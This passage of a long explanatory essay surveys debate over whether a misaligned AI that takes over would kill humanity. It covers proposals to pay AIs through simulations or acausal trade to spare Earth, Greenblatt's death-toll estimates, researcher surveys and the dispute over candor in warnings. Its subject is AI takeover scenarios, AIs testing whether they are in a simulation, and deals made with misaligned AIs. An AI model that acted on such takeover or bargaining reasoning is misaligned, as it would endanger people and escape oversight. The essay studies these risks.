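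As with slight caring, however, the AI would lose more from delaying its expansion than from giving up the planet. Matolcsi accepts this and estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of its resources from a year's delay. His figure is higher than Ord's because aliens might also be taking galaxies in the meantime. He proposes that the simulators offer the AI much more than it expects to lose, and he thinks successful humans could easily set aside a ten-millionth of their resources for this.

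If q is how often humans succeed, the AI gains on average when q times the share that successful humans give it is larger than (1 − q) times the share it gives up. The table shows how often humans would have to succeed for the AI to gain if they gave it a ten-millionth.

| What sparing people takes from the AI | Share of its resources | Humans must succeed in at least |
|---|---|---|
| One planet and no delay | At most one part in 10^21 | One world in 100 trillion |
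| A month's delay | One part in 60 billion | One world in 6,000 |
| A year's delay | One part in 5 billion | One world in 500 |
| A year's delay while aliens expand too | One part in 100 million | One world in 11 |

The AI therefore seems to lose very little in the trade if it gives up only Earth, but if it has to wait a year, the trade depends heavily on human success. Successful humans could make up for this by offering more. If they gave the AI a thousandth of what they had, even the last row would require humans to succeed in only one world in 100,000.

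The table omits the number of simulations because only the total payment matters. Ten planets in each of a million simulations are worth as much to this AI as ten million planets in one. Soares concluded that the simulations are unnecessary and that the plan is really a trade between worlds. Matolcsi largely agreed, but he would still run many of them, because the first AI to take over might not reason this way. Like many people, it might just consider whether it was probably in a simulation.

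Matolcsi hoped to get more from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. Simulators could guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50 percent chance if it only spared Earth, and at most 25 percent if it harmed people. Greenblatt objected that other civilizations could make the same kind of offer, so humans would be competing with them for the AI's cooperation. Matolcsi agreed that this extension was less likely to work than he had thought.

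### Trading with someone you never meet

Without the simulations, the plan is a form of acausal trade, in which agents that never interact cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. A successful human civilization could work out whether a particular AI would have spared its makers, and if so, devote some planets to that AI's goals. Expecting this, the AI would spare its makers, and both sides would get more of what they want.

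Evidential cooperation in large worlds requires even less, because the agents don't have to predict any particular partner. If the universe is big enough, it contains many minds that reason alike, so one mind's choice is evidence about what the others choose. Suppose each of a million civilizations can give up one planet to provide three planets' worth of something another civilization wants. A civilization that gives up its planet should expect the others to do the same and to receive the equivalent of three planets in return, whereas if it refuses, it should expect the others to refuse too. An AI might spare humans if it took its own restraint as evidence that distant civilizations would promote its goals. But the argument fails if the AI's reasoning has little in common with theirs, or if the AI counts only the effects it causes.

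In a 2024 paper, Bostrom considers a "cosmic host" of powerful beings, such as advanced aliens, simulators or superintelligences elsewhere, whose preferences or agreements may amount to a set of norms. He suggests that humans may have moral and prudential reasons to build AIs that respect these norms. An AI might spare humans if it expected the host to disapprove of an AI killing its makers, but nobody knows whether the host's norms would favor humans.

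### Whether enough worlds succeed

In his comments on the proposal, Soares questioned whether enough humans would succeed to fund it. He pointed out that giving humanity a 20 percent chance doesn't mean believing that humans succeed in 20 percent of worlds. An engineer might likewise give a bridge design a 20 percent chance of being sound, but if it is unsound, nearly every bridge built to it will fall. Soares thinks the outcome is probably almost fixed by now, but people don't know which way.

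He means the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch and each branch has a weight. If humanity were 75 even coin flips away from success, the successful branches would have about one part in 4 × 10^22 of the total weight. That is roughly one divided by the number of stars within reach, so the survivors could hand over everything they owned and buy only about one star for humans in the other branches.

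Matolcsi replied that the payers could come from a branch that split off 200 years ago rather than recently, or from any civilization similar enough to ours to think of the same plan. He also found it hard to believe that the near future was so fixed, since a war over Taiwan, for example, could halt chip production.

Greenblatt made this reply more precise with an argument about Soares himself. Suppose Soares's work lowers the chance of a takeover by only one in ten billion. A single quantum event around his conception could have decided whether someone like him existed. So one coin flip can change humanity's chances by about one in ten billion, vastly more than the figure for 75 flips allows. Soares agreed that 75 flips several decades ago could very likely have led to success, because different people would have been born. He still doubted that 75 flips could save people who were already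 close to a takeover.

He argued that people in branches that split off recently would care most about us, because they are nearly the same people as us, but that almost all of them die too. In his view, people in branches that split off long ago are more likely to survive, but they have many more doomed populations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

Greenblatt's answer was an insurance pool. In a simple example, three planets each have a 50 percent chance of losing to their own AI. Before anyone knows the outcome, they agree that any survivor will use up to a thousandth of its resources to pay the AIs on the other planets to spare their makers. If the outcomes are independent, everyone on a given planet dies only if all three lose, so the risk falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent.

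Soares compared humanity to a smoker with a large tumor who asks healthy people to share his medical bills. He argued that more competent civilizations could see how badly we were doing and leave us out, and that the members of a pool like ours would tend to fail together. If all three planets always won or lost together, pooling would leave the risk at 50 percent. Greenblatt replied that civilizations would want to join before they knew how competent they were. He thought even someone as pessimistic as Soares should expect more than one in a thousand similar civilizations to survive, enough to pay for the rest.

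Civilizations might reduce the risk of all failing together by choosing their strategies at random, an idea raised in a 2025 LessWrong question. Suppose there are two plans for handling AI, only one works, and nobody can tell which. If every civilization reasons its way to the same plan, there is a 50 percent chance that all of them lose. If each tosses a coin, about half survive and can pay AIs to spare the others. Many people would find it hard to leave the choice to a coin toss.

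### What the AI wants, and who else is bidding

Paying an AI requires knowing what it values. Soares pointed out that the AIs that took over different worlds would have different goals. One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, so survivors in one world would struggle to work out what had killed their counterparts in another.

Matolcsi thinks this isn't a problem if the simulators can meet the AI and let it use its ten planets as it likes. For trade without simulations, he suggested that survivors sample from the goals that AIs built by humans tend to have. A commenter objected that if it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goals, there are too many possible AIs to pay. Matolcsi answered that each branch could pick an AI at random to pay, so that across all the branches every AI would receive payments in proportion to how often it arises.

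Soares had argued that simulators couldn't tell the AIs that really arise from the far larger number that merely might. After a private exchange that began when Matolcsi offered him a bet, he conceded part of this point, accepting that simulators could wait until a species in their own region was about to launch a misaligned AI and use that AI as their sample.

He also noticed that this makes the disguise unnecessary, because the simulators could show themselves and buy the species from its AI. The plan then becomes a sale to nearby aliens again. He still expected the buyers' whims to matter a lot, though he withdrew his suggestion that almost none of them would be acting on a bargain.

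Another commenter thought that a victorious AI could also run simulations of its younger self and reward the copies that ignored human offers. If AIs won far more often than humans, they could run far more simulations. Matolcsi answered that the rewards would take most of the resources, and that people would offer more than such an AI because many of them would give up ten distant planets to save one Earth. An AI that valued all planets equally would never make that trade. Greenblatt accepted that humans could bargain only for a share proportional to their chances of success, but he thought that a hundred-millionth would probably be enough to keep people from being killed.

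### Whether the survivors would pay

Giving away ten planets to save one looks like a bad trade to anyone who wants as much good as possible across all worlds. Soares doubted that successful humans would make it, and suggested that one large universe of people might be worth more than two universes half its size. Matolcsi replied that most people don't care only about the total good, and that only a few would have to give anything up. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people could together give up a hundred-millionth of it. He found it inconsistent to warn people that AI will kill their children and then refuse to give up so little to save them.

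He also listed what he himself would pay for. An AI would receive ten planets for leaving people alone, minus an amount proportional to the number it killed while taking over. He would pay two planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free, and the same for uploads with experiences like those of physical people. It could earn another ten for improving life on Earth in ways that its inhabitants didn't really oppose.

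Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory, doubted that anyone can make such a promise today. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honor a solemn vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures. Dai answered that the sum would matter more to people in the far future, because those who wanted to fill the universe with good lives could use every additional star as well as the last, whereas extra money matters less and less to a rich person today.

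Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought people should promise only to consider the plan carefully later, because acausal trade could expose them to blackmail. Matolcsi then softened his pledge. He promised to remember how frightening it was not to know whether humanity would win, and to support the payments unless a serious new objection came up.

Oliver Habryka objected that the plan can't replace solving alignment, because all the resources offered to the AI come from worlds that solved it. The plan could extend the benefits of success but wouldn't make success more likely, so he thought it gave people little reason to act differently today. He also wondered why successful humans wouldn't just recreate Earth in their own universe. The people in worlds that failed to solve alignment would still die, and Matolcsi's offer is meant for people who care about that.

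### Whether the AI would believe it

A superintelligence might notice that it wasn't in a simulation, for instance by doing a calculation too large for any computer people could build today. Matolcsi agrees that present-day humans couldn't fool it, but his simulators would control many galaxies and have superintelligent help. As a last resort, they could use a real planet under an artificial sky and let life evolve there. They would also only need to fool the AI while it was young, since his rules require it to commit before it becomes much smarter.

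One commenter pointed out that an AI could leave people alive until it better understood whether aliens or simulators would pay it to spare them, and then kill them if the trade looked bad. Waiting would let it avoid giving up sunlight for Earth indefinitely. But it would still have to keep people alive through its early expansion, when sparing them would mean giving up the most.

The AI might also dismiss the argument. Matolcsi notes that some politically shrewd people would never give up anything real for hypothetical simulators. An AI could also suspect that its simulators had quite different aims, or want something so cruel that no decent simulator would agree to provide it.

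Even an AI that accepted the offer might kill many people while taking power, just as one that cared slightly about them might. Matolcsi's deductions would give it a reason to avoid pointless deaths, but he thinks the offer wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons on a country that stood in its way.

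## How likely forecasters think each ending is

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85 percent chance that a victorious AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because it cares about them a little or because aliens or simulators might reward it for doing so. He concludes that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and he leaves aside the possibility that our own world is a simulation.

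### How Greenblatt gets to 25 percent

Industrial expansion makes up the largest part of his estimate. He sees a 20 percent chance that a slight reason to spare people wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or racing against rivals. That leaves about a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI has such a reason and acts on it. He lowers the 20 percent to 15 because he also sees a 30 percent chance that the AI cares much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources.

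On these figures, expansion would kill a large share of humanity in 28 percent of takeovers (1 − 0.85 × 0.85). Greenblatt lowers this to 25 percent because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He thinks expansion would kill everyone in 15 percent of takeovers, and a large share of humanity but not everyone in another 10 percent.

He adds a 4 percent chance of extinction because the AI actively wants people dead or drastically changed. If expansion leaves survivors, he gives a 5 percent chance that the takeover itself kills everyone. If these risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives all of them is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 78 percent. That leaves a 22 percent chance of extinction, which he rounds to about 25.

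Many people could also die without the species dying out. Greenblatt expects expansion to kill about 14 percent of people through such cases. These cases all fall within the 85 percent of takeovers in which expansion leaves survivors, so expansion kills about 16 percent of people in an average takeover of that kind. The takeover itself kills another 25 percent on average. Together these would kill 1 − 0.84 × 0.75, or 37 percent, close to the 35 percent he uses. The overall share of people killed is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

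Greenblatt notes that survivors of the other 75 percent of takeovers could face outcomes as bad as death or worse. He doesn't estimate how often they would live in comfort.

### If the AI probably doesn't care

A commenter under the notes found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but couldn't put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans above 10 to 15 percent. The commenter gave about 1 percent to preferences the AI picked up in training, 1 percent to compensation from humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10 percent to aliens, which adds up to only 7 to 12 percent. The estimate for training is so low because the commenter thinks developers who could make an AI truly care about people would also have prevented the takeover.

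Greenblatt doesn't explain how he divides the deaths from expansion between extinction and lesser disasters. But his 15 percent for extinction equals the chance he gives that the AI has no reason to spare anyone, and he says that such an AI would kill everyone. If that is where the number comes from, readers can easily recalculate it using a different probability that the AI cares slightly about humans.

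| Chance of slight caring | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent (Greenblatt) | 22 percent | 50 percent |
| 50 percent | 54 percent | 70 percent |
| 15 percent (commenter's upper figure) | 86 percent | 91 percent |
| 10 percent (commenter's lower figure) | 91 percent | 94 percent |

Another recalculation assumes that three in five expansion disasters end in extinction, as in Greenblatt's own totals, no matter how rarely AIs care about people. The commenter's figures would then give a chance of extinction just under 60 percent. That assumption is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's premise that an AI with no reason to spare people kills everyone.

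The other inputs to the estimate have much less effect. Doubling both the chance that the AI wants people dead and the chance that the takeover itself kills everyone would raise the chance of extinction only from 22 to 30 percent. Two people could therefore agree about almost everything else in Greenblatt's notes and still differ by more than 60 percentage points on the chance of extinction because they disagree about whether an AI would care.

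### Other estimates that assume a takeover

Christiano's 50 percent chance of billions of deaths would include a takeover that killed two billion people and left six billion alive, so it isn't an estimate of extinction. Greenblatt's 50 percent measures something different, the average share of people killed.

Greenblatt has lowered his estimates. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die in that case, so a takeover would have about a 33 percent chance of causing extinction. When someone asked why the 50 percent figure was so high given his own arguments, he said he now felt closer to a third. He later edited the comment to say the chance was perhaps 40 percent that a takeover would kill more than half of people and 20 percent that it would kill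 more than 99 percent.

In his revised figures, extinction is at most 20 percent likely, so his 2025 estimate is slightly higher. Part of the increase may come from his later definition of extinction, which includes cases where the AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan but doesn't let human civilization continue. He left those cases out in 2023.

A LessWrong user gives a much higher estimate, expecting a takeover to kill about 89 percent of people. This user sees a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny group in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. The 89 percent figure is based on the assumptions that takeovers make up the first two groups and that the second group loses half of humanity on average, which gives (29 + 4) / 37. The 29 percent can't be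 compared directly with Greenblatt's chance of extinction, because it includes the zoo-like outcome and doesn't assume that a takeover has happened.

Greenblatt and this user disagree mainly about how likely intermediate death tolls are. Greenblatt expects many takeovers to kill about a third of humanity, while the user thinks a superintelligence would kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The user argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. The user also argues that armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths rise sharply. The user compares this to airliner accidents, in which it is rare for about half the passengers to die.

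The point about resistance seriously weakens scenarios in which an AI kills billions of people only as a side effect of building factories. It matters less if the AI could confine people before they understood the danger, or if the deaths came from a war that ended in surrender. The airliner comparison adds little, because the speeds and angles at which planes crash are not evidence of how an AI would treat people it had defeated.

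### Estimates that don't assume a takeover

Greenblatt's and Christiano's figures apply only if AIs take over. Multiplying them by the chance of a takeover gives the overall chance of extinction by this route. If a takeover is 20 percent likely, for example, Greenblatt's 25 percent becomes 5 percent.

According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Yudkowsky rejects percentages and argues that everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. In 2023, Carl Shulman objected that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that this was nearly certain. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), Soares says he means literally everyone and calls this the most likely outcome. That is a weaker claim than near-certainty, because the most likely of several outcomes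 can have a chance of only 40 percent.

Someone who thinks there is a 95 percent chance that superhuman AI will take over and kill everyone must think a takeover is at least 95 percent likely and that, if one happens, everyone's death is at least 95 percent likely. Greenblatt could be certain of a takeover and still put the chance of extinction at only 25 percent.

In September 2026, several researchers gave figures after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. International Business Times reports the view of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind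 and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania), a Czech article about a series of video interviews, includes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

| Who | Chance of extinction | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10 percent | Within a decade | None |
| Hinton | 10 percent is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within a decade | None |
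| Nanda | At least 10 percent | Not given | None |
| Irving | About 50 percent | Not given | None |
| Williams, as reported | 70 percent | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an estimated chance of avoiding extinction is uninformative unless its time span and assumptions are stated.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's. If a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, Hubinger's 10 percent requires at least a 40 percent chance of takeover within a decade. Irving's 50 percent would be impossible, because even a certain takeover would give only a 25 percent chance of extinction. Either these researchers think a takeover is much deadlier than Greenblatt does, or they are including other dangers, such as people using AI to make a weapon. The short statements in these reports don't make clear which explanation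 is right.

Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and not everyone who spoke up gave a probability of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which could still leave everyone alive.

The interviews are also a poor guide to what researchers in general believe. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made them, contacted people through its own connections. It says that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that safety researchers were overrepresented.

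### What surveys of researchers measure

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median answer was 10 percent and the average was 18.3 percent, according to the Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

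The question combines two of the endings. One researcher might answer 10 percent by giving extinction 9 percent and survival without power 1 percent, while another might give the same answer with those two figures reversed. A researcher who expected people to live in comfort without influence would have to decide whether this was as severe as extinction. The question also doesn't assume a takeover, so the answers can't be compared with Greenblatt's 25 percent or Christiano's 50 percent.

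The median was 5 percent in 2023, but the doubling exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, gives the 2023 average as 16.2 percent, only about two points below the latest average. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 percent. If a couple of dozen had answered below 10, the median would have been below 10 too.

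AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 percent replied. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, Grace explains that she tried to keep worried people from dominating an earlier round by not revealing the topic in the invitation and by paying researchers to take part. She also calculated that the 2023 median would still have been 5 percent if the least worried 5 percent had dropped out and another 5 percent had skipped the question.

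This calculation covers only people who started the survey. In 2023, 85 percent of those contacted never took it. AI Impacts compared the demographics of some of these nonrespondents with those of respondents, but demographics don't measure how worried the nonrespondents were. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less than they used to.

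Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and their average answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since the survey, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be more worried than most.

The wording of a question also affects forecasts, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Answers to the extinction question varied less, with each of its three versions producing a median of 5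 or 10 percent in 2023. But all three versions combined extinction with disempowerment, so the results don't show how likely researchers think each one is.

### Forecasts of extinction alone

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction separately in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) debated their estimates. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so an AI that kept only 4,000 people alive in a reserve would have caused extinction by its definition, but not by Greenblatt's.

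*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's forecasts into annual risks for the years up to 2100. Among forecasters who did not answer exactly zero, the median risk of extinction from AI was 0.0129 percent a year, which adds up to about 1 percent by 2100. Forecasts for the whole period ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37 percent at the 95th.

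Subtracting this 1 percent from the 10 percent in the AI Impacts survey doesn't show that researchers think survival without power is nine times as likely as extinction. Different people answered the two questions, more than two years apart, and one forecast stopped at 2100 while the main version of the other had no end date. The gap may only mean that superforecasters worry less about AI than AI researchers do.

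In late spring 2026, the institute also asked for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. A takeover that left everyone alive wouldn't count, however little power people kept.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about a loss of power without mass death. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they give a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. In that case, though, human rulers would gain the power, not AIs.

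## Whether the difference between the endings matters

Greenblatt expects about a quarter of takeovers to end in extinction. The commenter who doubted that an AI would care about people would have to expect extinction in about nine out of ten. But in Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt writes that such disagreements shouldn't much change what people do. He thinks that on most worldviews it makes little practical difference whether a takeover kills 25 percent of people or 90 percent, or whether the chance of extinction is 10 percent or 90 percent. Humans would lose power either way, and the future would probably be much worse than it could have been.

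His conclusion holds for some values and some decisions but not for others.

### Why the ending might matter little

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares told Christiano that he wasn't arguing with high confidence that humanity would have no future. People might live on in an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo or even around a star of their own. He hadn't thought much about which was most likely, because it "doesn't much matter" next to securing the cosmic endowment for a future full of worthwhile lives. If humans kept only the Sun, they would hold at most one part in 10^21 of the reachable stars, so extinction would add only that fraction to the loss. Nesov uses the same comparison to argue that strong permanent disempowerment counts as an existential risk.

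The comparison assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of lives. Bostrom estimated that there could be 10^16 lives if humans stay on Earth and at least 10^32 if biological humans spread through the reachable universe. Someone who thought that each tenfold increase in lives added the same value would conclude that a humanity confined to Earth keeps half of the possible value (16/32), while extinction loses all of it. Few people hold exactly this view, but many think that the first billion happy lives matter more than a billion added to a trillion.

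Christiano reaches a practical conclusion close to Soares's for different reasons. He considers a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance that billions of people die unacceptable, so the exact number has little effect on how much he worries about AI. He also cares about humanity building an excellent and flourishing civilization, which a takeover could prevent even if nobody died.

This reasoning works for yes-or-no decisions. An engineer would close a bridge whether its chance of collapsing today was 10 percent or 90 percent. The reasoning works less well when people have to decide how much to give up for safety, such as how many years to delay a useful technology. A LessWrong user was puzzled that anyone could call a 50 percent chance of extinction practically as alarming as a 95 percent chance, since the higher figure ought to be almost twice as alarming.

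Survival could also be worse than extinction. Many people would choose extinction over an AI keeping people alive in misery for thousands of years. In the comments under MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, Kokotajlo put the chance of literal extinction below 50 percent but called this "cold comfort", because some plausible alternatives are so bad. He thought something comparably bad was more than 50 percent likely.

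### Why the ending might matter a great deal

Shulman objected to Soares that most people care much more about whether AI will kill them, their families and their society than about who controls the cosmic endowment. Soares agreed that many people say so when asked, but guessed that on reflection they would realize they were mistaken. Nobody can check what people would conclude after long reflection, and they vote and choose their work according to their current preferences.

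A simple model shows how much depends on those preferences. Suppose a person gives weight w to the lives of people alive today and 1 − w to humanity's long-term future, and that a takeover destroys that whole future and kills a share d of the people alive. The person then loses a fraction (1 − w) + wd of what they care about. The table applies this formula to Greenblatt's two death tolls.

| Weight on people alive today | Loss if 25 percent die | Loss if 90 percent die |
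|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99.3 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 62.5 percent | 95 percent |
| 90 percent | 32.5 percent | 91 percent |

For someone in the top row, it hardly matters which death toll is right, but for someone in the bottom row, the deadlier takeover is nearly three times as bad. The model understates how bad takeovers that leave survivors are, because it counts life without power as no loss to the people living it.

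In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi writes that he has become more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing in them, but that he still gives a lot of weight to not wanting AIs to kill his friends and their children. His plan to reward AIs for sparing Earth serves that part of his values. He also sympathizes with the view that it would be a huge tragedy if humans kept Earth and lost the rest of the universe, and he warns readers not to become complacent.

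Concern for people alive today can also lead someone to accept more risk. In the discussion of MIRI's strategy, Matthew Barnett put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent this century and about 1 percent in the next five years. He opposed a shutdown because he thought AI would greatly reduce deaths and make people much richer. Without AI, he argued, most people now alive would die anyway and the next generation would replace them in a much poorer world. He also doubted that a global pause would make AI much safer.

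Another commenter suspected that half or more of people might refuse a 20 percent chance of dying in the next five years in return for an 80 percent chance of a longer life with far better technology. Someone else expected most of humanity to accept if the deaths came 10 to 30 years from now instead.

Beliefs about how a takeover would end change this gamble a lot. Suppose a takeover is 40 percent likely and everyone otherwise lives a long life. A person has a 40 percent chance of dying if takeovers kill everyone, but only a 10 percent chance if they kill a quarter of people. Someone who cares only about their own survival might refuse the first gamble and accept the second. Someone who cares only about the long-term future has a 40 percent chance of losing it in both cases. So the people who care most about which ending is likely may also be the ones most swayed towards taking the risk by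 evidence that most people would survive.

They might be too ready to accept losing power. One commenter replied to Barnett that an AI with the technology to make people immortal could also kill all of them with negligible effort, so the hope of very long lives doesn't fit well with the hope that an AI would spare people because killing them is too much effort. People without power, and their children, would also depend on the AI's goodwill for life. Even a parent who cares nothing about distant galaxies has a reason to mind losing power if that goodwill might not last a century.

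### The dispute about candor

Shulman's point about what people care about was part of a more serious complaint. He argued that if some humans would probably survive, claims of almost certain extinction could frighten people who care little about the cosmic endowment into worrying more about AI. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the latest emissions target would soon kill everyone. Because the extinction claim is so useful to people with Soares's priorities, Shulman wanted to be sure they had checked it as carefully as they would an inconvenient one.

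Soares answered that he meant what he said. As far as he could see, every plausible future after such a takeover involved the AI destroying people's bodies, which he would squarely call death. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he expected humans to live on in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He considered some stranger possibilities at least plausible, such as aliens restoring people, but saw no need to mention them every time. He pointed out that most people believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about deadly dangers without adding a caveat.

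Shulman thanked him for the clarification and said that his remaining objections were about whether the claim was true. That largely settles whether Soares was sincere, but not how carefully he had checked the claim. Earlier in the discussion, Soares had confirmed that he didn't think about the subject much, because he was focused on making the future of the universe wonderful. That was a weak basis for such a confident warning. He and Yudkowsky have since defended the claim at length in the supplement to their 2025 book, so this criticism now applies much less, even if their defense is wrong.

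In his exchange with Christiano about kindness, Soares said he was partly persuaded that leaving out the possibility that an AI might store scans of people's brains and run them later could mislead people. He considered adding footnotes about this, though he didn't find the possibility very comforting. Yudkowsky said that he sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. He thought this covered the relevant hopes and uncertainties without raising ideas too strange for most audiences to judge.

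Matolcsi responded more sharply to Soares's suggestion that humans in worlds that succeed might refuse to offer AIs in other worlds resources to spare people. If this was Soares's real objection, Matolcsi wrote, he and Yudkowsky should tell audiences that promising a billionth of humanity's future resources could make their children much safer, but that the two of them would rather not promise it. Otherwise they should stop talking about children dying. But Soares also doubted that enough worlds would succeed to make the trade work, and someone who expects a plan to fail has no duty to advertise it.

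Matolcsi thinks people can still give a strong and truthful warning that there is a relatively large chance of children dying in disasters caused by AI, since his plan wouldn't reliably protect Earth and a takeover could be very violent. He would put more emphasis on the takeover, because predicting a takeover is easier to defend than predicting that everyone dies, and because people dislike the idea of AIs ruling over humanity.

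Other critics object to slogans such as "notkilleveryoneism", which some people use as a name for work on AI risk. One compared the name to describing efforts to limit Vladimir Putin's power as stopping him from killing everyone in the United States. Putin might conceivably do that if he ruled the world, but most people who oppose him have other reasons. The emphasis on extinction may also have misled people about what others in the field believe. A reader of the 2023 discussion had thought that almost everyone considered extinction by far the most likely result of misaligned AI, and was surprised to find so much disagreement.

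In 2024, MIRI set out a strategy to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It believes they will pass strong enough laws only if policymakers understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their children. MIRI rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic. It explained that it was "simply telling the truth as we know it", that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that many people at other organizations agree with it privately but say something milder in public. In another 2024 post, MIRI called this kind of honesty a good default. When a commenter suggested that the strategy should openly say it was a long shot, the reply included the sentence "we mostly just expect to die".

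This policy rules out saying things MIRI doesn't believe, but it doesn't answer Shulman's worry about checking. MIRI also argues that only the full message will motivate the drastic measures it wants. That would be just as true if the message were exaggerated, so it gives no reason to think the message is accurate.

Christiano doubts that the stronger claim helps persuade people. He thinks it is easy to argue that a takeover would be frightening, might well kill billions and would be a very serious matter even if nobody died. He thinks arguing that the chance of death after a takeover is 100 percent rather than 50 adds little to that case and draws people into arguments where they look unreasonable.

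Neither he nor MIRI offered a test of how audiences respond, and MIRI says it is hard to measure how well its interviews and articles work. A direct test would warn one audience about extinction and a similar one about losing control, then ask both what they would do about it. The result might settle which warning is more persuasive, but not which is more accurate.

### What people would do differently if survival were likely

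People who expect humans to survive a takeover have more reason to try to influence how an AI would treat the survivors. In 2024, the researcher Lukas Finnveden proposed "backup plans", meaning work to make a misaligned AI treat humans better in case alignment fails. For example, developers might train a model both to follow instructions and to respect the wishes of weaker beings in general. They might also avoid training that encourages spite.

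Suppose this raised the chance that a victorious AI cares slightly about people from 50 to 60 percent. If industrial expansion kills everyone only when the AI doesn't care about people at all, Greenblatt's other figures imply that the chance of extinction after a takeover would fall from 54 to 45 percent. To someone who cares only about preventing extinction, that is worth as much as cutting the chance of a takeover by a sixth, for instance from 30 to 25 percent. It is worth almost nothing to someone who cares only about the cosmic endowment, whereas the lower chance of a takeover would save a twentieth of the endowment in expectation.

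Soares would expect backup plans to fail, since he thinks that making an AI care slightly is almost as hard as aligning it. They could also backfire by producing an AI whose distorted concern for people leads it to keep them alive in misery. People working on backup plans therefore need to consider what kind of caring the plans would produce, and encouraging an AI to leave people alone might be safer than encouraging a strong interest in them.

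People could also make deals with AIs. Before a takeover, a company might offer a misaligned AI computing power, or a promise not to delete it, if it revealed its goals. Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs would be more likely to accept. The offer would be worth making whichever ending was likely, because it might prevent the takeover. Rewarding an AI for treating people well after a takeover, as Matolcsi proposes, makes sense only if the AI might otherwise be undecided about sparing them. He published his proposal mainly so that a future AI could read it and conclude that some humans would really give the reward. Publishing takes little effort, so even a small chance of success might justify it.

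Greenblatt considers kindness and trade good reasons to doubt that everyone would die, but he wrote that it seems "totally insane to depend on this". One commenter thought that hoping for help from aliens was a sign of having given up, because such help hardly depends on anything people do now.

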